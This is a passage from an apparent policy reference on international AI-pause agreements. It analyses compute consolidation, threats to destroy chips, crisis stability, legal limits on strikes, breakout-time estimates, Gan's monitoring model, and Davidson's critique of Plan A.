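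The destruction would also extend well beyond data centres. If chip factories and robots survived, the cheater could quickly rebuild, so Plan A puts these where the rival could destroy them too. By the late 2030s, such factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the bombing without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but it would also remove the last chance for a person to notice a mistake.

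Davidson also has two practical objections. The first is that a state that cheated could fly in troops to defend its data centres abroad, and might already have disabled the codes meant to stop its chips. One remedy is to ban the owner's armed forces from the host country and its surroundings. The second objection is that if Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be near the United States and others near China. The United States would then depend on China to destroy the European chips it couldn't reach.

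Kokotajlo agrees that the costs of destroying compute would be huge but thinks this is useful, because if they were low, governments would threaten to do it over tariffs. He accepts that a confident American president might assume other states were bluffing and go ahead, but argues that those states would let this happen only if they thought the risk was fairly low. His argument addresses the case where other states are unconvinced of the danger, but not Davidson's case, where they are frightened but can't bring themselves to wreck their own economies in the few days available.

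Davidson proposes instead to ban new data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. A cheater would then have fewer chips to race with, and building more would take time. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable variant but points out that algorithms, unlike chips, can't be destroyed once they exist. Davidson's version looks safer against seizure, because it leaves less at each site for a host to take or a rival to bomb.

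The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the AI Futures Project explains how each side could ruin the other but not how they would settle a dispute before it came to that. In a 2031 episode of the project's scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results with AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until China accepts the ban on condition that the United States does too. A member of the project replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and invited critics to propose a better procedure.

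The gap matters because Plan A rates the deal about as likely as not to break down. It rates secret cheating as a smaller concern. In a comment on *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, someone who appears to be on the team estimates a chance of about 10% that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040.

### How fear of an attack could cause one

Strategists call a situation crisis-stable if neither side gains by acting first when war looks likely. A pooled facility can give both sides a reason to act first. The host may seize the chips while it still can if it expects an attack, and a rival may attack because it fears a seizure, even when the host was not planning one.

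The rival's decision depends on how sure it is. Let p be the probability that a seizure is under way, L the loss it would suffer if the seizure succeeded and C the cost of attacking, including retaliation. If an attack would certainly work, the rival does better by attacking when:

p > C / L

Even good monitoring may leave p low, because seizures are rare. Suppose a host has a 2% chance of seizing its facility in a given year. Monitoring detects 95% of seizures but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. Over 1,000 years, it would raise 19 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only 28% of alarms would be real. If false alarms occurred in 1% of the years without a seizure, 66% of alarms would be real.

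If attacking a small host would do the rival a tenth as much harm as a successful seizure, the rival should attack in both cases, although in the first it would be wrong almost three times out of four. If the host has nuclear weapons and attacking it would do the rival half as much harm as a successful seizure, the rival should attack only in the second case. These invented numbers illustrate why a small host is more likely than a nuclear-armed one to be attacked over a false alarm. A camera failure, a coup or a cut cable might be enough to cause one.

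The host can make a similar calculation. In Aarne and Petrie's game model, complying with an agreement is worth 1 to a state, and a seizure with a 60% chance of success is worth about 0.8, so the host should comply. But suppose the host fears that a rival will bomb the facility anyway, which would halve the value of complying. Seizing the chips is then the better choice if the host puts the chance of an attack above about 38%. Friedman warns of this pressure under Plan A, where each side's most valuable assets would be deliberately exposed and an owner might feel it had to use them or lose them.

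The pressure on the host to move first is greatest if the site holds a dangerous model, because the host can copy the weights within hours and a later attack won't get them back. If the site holds only idle chips, a few hours' head start gains the host almost nothing, so it can wait to see whether the threat is real.

An agreement could reduce the danger by giving the host a quick way to prove its innocence. If cameras failed, for example, the host could have six hours to switch off the whole site. A large cluster draws so much power that other states should be able to confirm from its heat or its grid connection that it had stopped. Refusing to switch it off would be much stronger evidence of a seizure than the camera failure. The agreement could also require other states to try cutting the power or shutting the site down remotely before bombing it, unless the host had already blocked both.

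### One large site or several, in a strong state or a weak one

Spreading chips over several sites makes an attack less likely to disable all of them. If each attack on a site has an 80% chance of disabling it, an attacker has an 80% chance of stopping a million chips kept at one site, but only about an 11% chance of stopping all of them if they are split across ten. The attacker would probably miss one or two sites, and a single surviving site with 100,000 H100s could be enough for a forbidden training run.

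A rival has less to gain from striking first if the compute is dispersed across several sites. Missiles that carried several warheads created a similar problem for nuclear planners. One incoming warhead could destroy many on the ground, which rewarded whoever fired first. In 1993 the United States and Russia signed a treaty to ban such missiles on land, though it never came into force. A single giant data centre is a similar target. An agreement therefore has to choose between one site that others can reliably destroy after a seizure and several that give them less reason to attack in a panic.

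| Host and layout | As a deterrent to seizure | In a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Great power, one large site | Easy to hit, but rivals fear nuclear war | False alarms are unlikely to lead to an attack |
| Great power, many sites | Weak, since some sites would survive | Fairly stable, but a seizure would probably succeed |
| Small state, one large site | Strong, unless a great power protects it | A rival may attack on poor evidence |
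| Small state, many sites | Moderate; air defences matter more | Less reason to attack first |

The threat is thus most believable against the hosts least able to exploit the chips. Against the United States or China, it may deter only through a general fear that a seizure could escalate out of control. That kind of fear restrained both sides in the Cold War, but a government that expects superintelligence within weeks might accept the risk.

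Plan A proposes moving the great powers' chips to weaker states. This lowers the risk of nuclear war and makes the threat to attack the chips easier to carry out, but it also gives rivals less reason to hesitate after a false alarm. The trade-off may be reasonable if the chips are in remote areas and rivals take reversible steps first, though neither government has shown any sign of accepting it.

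### The law on attacking a facility in another state

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto this. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Many governments accept that a state may use force to stop an imminent attack, but far fewer accept preventive war against a danger that may arise later.

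The usual legal test for striking before being attacked comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in the United States in 1837 because it had been supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later argued that such an attack was lawful only if the need for self-defence was immediate and overwhelming and left no time to deliberate. Training an AI system is not an armed attack, so a state that bombed a seized cluster would have to argue that the finished system would be used against it almost at once. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

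Article XII of the MIRI draft declares that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party, and that self-defence may require acting first. The parties can agree to this, but the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The clause would have even less legal force against a state that never signed.

If the facility is in a third state, that state has rights too. If the United States broke the deal and China sent troops to an American data centre in Mongolia, China would be using force on the territory of a country that had done nothing wrong. American troops entering Canada without permission would be invading a NATO ally. Because international law does not recognise the annexation of territory by force, a treaty would have to describe the operation as a temporary entry to disable the chips.

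The host's consent would solve much of this. A state can lawfully invite foreign forces onto its territory, so Canada or Mongolia could agree in the hosting treaty to let a named state disable a named site after a defined breach. Lawyers disagree about whether consent given years earlier still counts if the government of the day objects. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Cyprus accepted that Britain, Greece and Turkey could each take action to restore its constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and Turkish troops are still there. A hosting treaty should therefore let the host switch off the site before foreign troops arrive, permit the troops only to disable the chips, and set a date by which they must leave.

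## Whether consolidation shortens or lengthens breakout time

Threats of attack, locks and missing parts all help only if other states have time to act before a breakout succeeds. Whether consolidation gives them more or less time depends on which state attempts the breakout and what would otherwise happen to the chips. Compared with leaving chips scattered and unmonitored, consolidation makes secret breakouts much slower. It also slows open breakouts by states that send their chips abroad, barely affects those by a great power that hosts its own chips, and probably speeds up those by a small host. Compared with destroying the chips, consolidation makes an open breakout far faster for every state.

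### Hosts and non-hosts under four arrangements

The table shows roughly how long a forbidden training run of 10^26 FLOP would take. That size is only a benchmark, since nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need. The open estimates assume a cluster of 100,000 H100s and no hidden chips. The covert estimates assume 10,000 hidden H100s, except in the first row, where nobody is looking. The figure of a decade comes from Scher and colleagues, and the rest are this reference's own estimates.

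| Where the state's chips are | Own AI laboratories: covert | Own AI laboratories: open | Relies on foreign companies: covert | Relies on foreign companies: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered and unmonitored | 2 to 5 weeks | 2 to 5 weeks | About a year | About a year |
| Pooled at home (host) | 4 to 11 months | 3 to 7 weeks | A year or more | Several months to a year |
| Pooled abroad (non-host) | 4 to 11 months | 5 months to a year | A year or more | A year or more; several years under an embargo |
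| Destroyed, along with chip factories | 4 to 11 months | A decade or more | A year or more | A decade or more |

If nobody monitors the chips, breaking out openly is no faster than breaking out in secret. The United States or China could start training at once in a data centre that its own companies run. A state that relies on foreign companies would first have to recruit researchers, take over sites from several owners and link clusters that were not designed to work together.

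If a well-prepared great power breaks out openly, pooling its chips at home delays it by only a week or two, the time it needs to expel the inspectors and take control of the site. A small host may break out sooner than it would have with scattered chips, because pooling under the agreement has already put a large working cluster on its territory.

Covert breakout slows down much more. Inspectors would notice a large forbidden run on declared chips, so the state would have to use hidden ones. By the training-time formula, the run would take about four months on 10,000 H100s at best, or 11 months at the speed Meta reached with Llama 3. Intelligence services can probably find a site of that size. A more cautious government might hide only 1,000 chips, but the run would take between three and nine years.

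If a state's chips are abroad, the country that hosts them can cut the power as soon as the owner breaks the agreement. The owner then has to obtain new chips and build a place to use them.

Destroying the declared chips does not slow a project that has already hidden some. Ten thousand hidden chips matter little while the world has at least 17 million H100-equivalents, but they might be the largest cluster anywhere if everyone else destroyed theirs. However, a ban on all AI data centres would make a hidden one easier to recognise, because nobody could pass it off as a lawful business.

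### Building a new data centre

How fast a non-host can break out openly depends largely on how fast it can build a data centre. Finke uses Epoch AI data from 2026 to put the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at about four months, which matches the 122 days xAI needed in Memphis for 100,000 H100s. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site would take 12 months. With four months of construction and two to five weeks of training, a non-host that already had the chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about five months.

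A gigawatt site would support about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and could complete the same run in one to three days. The smaller site would therefore produce a model of this size sooner. A run of 10^27 FLOP, including construction, would take 8 to 15 months at the smaller site and just over 12 months at the gigawatt site. A state that wanted a more powerful system would lose little time by building the larger site, and it could run far more copies of the finished model.

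These are the fastest cases, and most governments would be slower. Finke also warns that construction times may fall, for example if the smallest data centres that the agreement restricts become easier to build. The figures are for a state outside the agreement that has acquired chips and is starting to build, while the members have no reliable way to predict or prevent it. An agreement that tracked every new chip would give its members earlier warning, because they would see the order before construction began.

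Getting the chips could take longer than putting up the building. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, AI companies' leaders consistently name chip manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck on new compute. Renting an H100 costs more than it did several years ago, even though newer chips are available. A non-host that suddenly wanted 100,000 chips would have to wait in line at a few suppliers, most of them in countries that belong to the agreement. A state that already has the chips would therefore need at least five months, and a year is more realistic for one that has to order them.

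A small state that doesn't host the compute also needs time to catch up in research. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### Why the MIRI draft keeps the chips

Scher and colleagues concede that keeping the chips may leave breakout time too short, whereas a country without chips or a supply chain might need "a decade or more" to rebuild.

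Their proposal keeps the chips anyway because they want an agreement that governments might accept and that lets people continue using existing, safe AI models. They describe this as a balance between political viability and effectiveness, and admit they may not have struck it well.

Scher and colleagues give no calculation for their estimate of a decade. It is plausible for most countries, since very few can make advanced chips, but less certain for China. In early 2025, Chinese scientists completed a prototype of a machine for making cutting-edge chips, according to OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, a summary of a Reuters investigation. The team included former ASML engineers, who had reverse-engineered the company's technology. A prototype under test is far from a working chip industry, but it suggests a great power could rebuild in less than a decade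 if its engineers remembered how the machines worked.

Governments could also destroy some of the chips. If a site kept 10,000 of its 100,000 H100s, a 10^26 FLOP run would take at least four months instead of 12 days, and the remaining chips could still run existing models for the public. This would cost less than destroying all the chips and would give other states months to respond. Scher and colleagues don't examine this option in their discussion of breakout, though it would keep some of the benefits they want to preserve.

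### Gan's model of a shrinking window

Breakout time also changes while an agreement is in force. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their AI, but their stocks of chips keep growing. Gan asks how long the leader has to react if the follower secretly resumes development.

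The follower advances through its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done. As the gap closes, it has less left to learn from the leader, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, although it starts only six months behind.

The leader stays ahead if:

D + ℓ < T

D is the time it takes to detect the secret programme, ℓ is the time the leader takes to respond by restarting its own AI programme, and T is the time the follower needs to catch up. If the pause was due to end sooner than D + ℓ, the time left in the pause replaces D + ℓ.

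The catch-up time, T, falls during the pause because a follower that cheats later has more chips to use. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, and T falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. Inspectors who took ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later, even though neither country's AI had improved.

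Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each government, an open race is worth 1.0 to each, and a breakout that nobody answers in time is worth 3.2 to the government that cheats. If the other government discovers the breakout in time, it restarts and both return to the open race. Cheating is no better than cooperating once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

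Neither government will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, since that is all it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At the price Gan assumes, 1.5 buys monitoring that takes 6.89 months to reach a 32% chance of discovery. Cooperation therefore stops working after month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
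| None | 18.9 |
| Responding takes one month | 14.8 |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Gan doesn't model consolidation, but consolidation should make monitoring cheaper because inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. If it halved the cost of monitoring, cooperation could last about a year longer. Freezing the stock of chips would prolong cooperation even more. In Gan's equations, the catch-up time falls only because compute grows, so with a fixed stock it would stay the same throughout the pause.

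The dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. The values assigned to cooperation and breakout are not based on evidence, and the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements. The model has no false alarms. It also assumes that the follower has 12 months to discover a breakout by the leader, however many chips the leader adds. If that period shrinks too, cooperation may last only until month 12.4.

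The model also treats any lead as decisive. In the example, a leader that failed to notice the cheating and waited out a 36-month pause would fall behind for a while, but would still be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts. If only that milestone counted, cheating would give the follower no decisive advantage.

In this model, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a government that attempted a breakout anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The two countries would need six times as much monitoring to cut that success rate to 10% at the start of the pause. That much monitoring would reduce each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

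### Applying the model to an open seizure

Gan's paper is about secret programmes. Applying it to a seizure is this reference's own step. If a host expels inspectors from a pooled facility, other states know at once, so D is close to zero and the condition becomes:

ℓ < T

The host's decision now depends mainly on whether it expects the others to respond in time, and hardly at all on the cost of monitoring. With Gan's payoffs, the host should comply if it thinks there is at least a 32% chance that they will. A host that expects months of argument might well put the chance lower.

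The table shows the longest response time that would still work. The second row uses Gan's formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader, and assumes the follower has a seventh of the leader's compute. The other rows come from Gan's results.

| Who breaks out | At the start of the pause | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower in Gan's main example | 12 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
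| Follower with a seventh of the leader's compute | 9.9 months | 5.7 months | 3.1 months |
| Follower with as much compute as the leader | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |
| Leader, if a year's progress at the original speed is decisive | 12 months | 7 months | 3.9 months |

The follower in the main example is much weaker than China. Its own research matches what a country with 1.7% of the leader's compute could do. China has about a seventh of American compute, and Finke puts its models about seven months behind, so the second row is a better guide. After two years of growth in compute, other states would have about three months to respond to a Chinese seizure and four to an American one, which is often less time than sanctions take to hurt.

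These periods measure how long the follower in Gan's model needs to overtake the leader's best AI. That takes more than one training run, so they are longer than the three to seven weeks a great power would need for a 10^26 FLOP run. Other states would be wise to plan for the shorter period if a single run might produce a dangerous model.

The leader also needs usable chips to restart. If its chips are in a third country, or need a permission that the offender can withhold, getting them running again may take months. Building a new data centre would take at least four months, which is already too long after two years in the case shown in the second row. A state that sends its chips abroad therefore slows both its own breakout and its response to anyone else's. It would have to stop the offender by other means, or keep a reserve at home that its rivals could cite as evidence of bad faith.

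### The "dry tinder" objection to Plan A

Davidson's Forethought essay makes a similar argument against Plan A. It compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to study it. If the fire gets in, it will spread much faster than it would have before. The tinder represents the stock of chips, which Plan A allows to grow. From the plan's own estimates, Davidson calculates that an intelligence explosion would be 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 600 times as fast in 2040.

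Under Plan A, companies can research new algorithms but must publish them, and the body that governs the deal decides which are too dangerous to use. This adds to the danger of breakout, because a state that broke out could adopt all the forbidden algorithms almost immediately. During the 2030s, a growing number of companies and countries would also have enough chips and know-how to attempt a breakout. Each might fear that another could have superintelligence within a week, which would give it a reason to go first.

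According to Davidson, how much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would have been without the deal. If an ordinary race was already 99% likely to end in human extinction, a faster one can hardly be much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, Plan A could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

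The AI Futures Project calls Davidson's criticism constructive in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* notes that the project's main answer to the problem is mutually assured compute destruction, but Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat.

One LessWrong reader of the Forethought essay objects that nobody could compress a year of progress into a day, because some steps take a fixed time. If an experiment needs a week to produce results, more chips will not produce them sooner. This is a good reason to doubt the figure for 2040, though less so the one for 2033. Even an explosion that took two months would leave other states very little time.

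Another reader thinks that current AI systems learn new skills too slowly to set off an intelligence explosion by themselves, and that the real danger is the chips. Human researchers could make a breakthrough at an unpredictable time, when the chips needed to exploit it are already in place. On this view, governments should worry about the stock of chips whether or not they expect today's methods to lead to superintelligence.

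A comment on Forethought's site suggests that good enough verification of compute would solve most of the problems Davidson describes. Verification would help against a secret breakout, but it cannot make anyone act after an open seizure, which everyone would already know about.

Davidson's alternative is to halt chip production while software improves slowly. The risk is that new algorithms are more likely than chips to leak to secret projects. To reduce that risk, Davidson suggests favouring algorithms that work well only at large scale, and designing the best software for particular hardware so that it runs badly on anything else. He also argues that a halt is easier to reverse than a build-up, because a government that began with few chips could build more later, but one that had built a vast stock would be very reluctant to destroy it.

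Some people who worked on Plan A are open to a version with fewer chips. In a discussion the AI Futures Project started about the scenario, a member of the Lightcone team that helped produce it estimates that heavy limits on compute could gain 15 to 30 years even if algorithms kept improving. Elsewhere in the discussion, a co-author says a complete shutdown of AI development might be better than Plan A.

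The MIRI draft restricts research as well as training, so a state that broke out would have fewer unused algorithms to draw on than under Plan A. But the draft still allows monitored chips, and breakout time would shrink as their number grew. Limiting the total number of chips would address this directly.

### How much a great power gains from consolidation

Consolidation may add very little to a great power's options, because most of its chips are already within its reach. The evidence mostly supports this for the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google alone owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's compute. Washington would need to take control of only a handful of companies to command most of the chips in the country.

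The United States could also consolidate compute without any agreement. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an American national project could bring together about 27 million H100-equivalents, which would need about 7.4 GW of power. These chips could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, or 3,000 times the benchmark run of 10^26 FLOP.

Consolidation also wouldn't move many chips. About 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, according to a summary of Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours. Gathering the rest would add about 1% to what a great power could seize at large sites. In the United States, that is about 120,000 H100-equivalents. They could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about ten days at best, or four weeks at the speed Meta reached, but the government would already have 100 times as much compute at the large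 sites.

The argument fails if the great power also hosts other countries' chips. China has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If it hosted the roughly 3 million now outside both China and the United States, seizing them would give it 4.7 million, nearly three times what it has today. The same chips would increase the American total by only a quarter. To leave a great power's options unchanged, an agreement would have to keep foreign chips off that power's territory.

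Consolidation can shorten breakout time if the agreement merges existing sites into larger clusters, because a million chips in a single building are easier to use for one training run than a million spread over ten data centres. The MIRI draft avoids most of this problem by letting large data centres stay where they are.

A host can gain more from other states' restraint than from the extra chips. Today an American government that started a race would compete with everyone else's compute. If the other parties had switched off or locked their chips, a host that seized the chips on its territory would have the only large clusters running until the others could restart. The United States would go from about 72% of the world's usable compute to nearly all of it without acquiring any more chips.

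Consolidation does stop a great power from training a large model in secret. Without monitoring, it could train a 10^26 FLOP model in an ordinary data centre, and its rivals might not find out until the model was finished. If inspectors were in its large data centres, it would have to expel them first, which would alert its rivals three to seven weeks before the model was ready.
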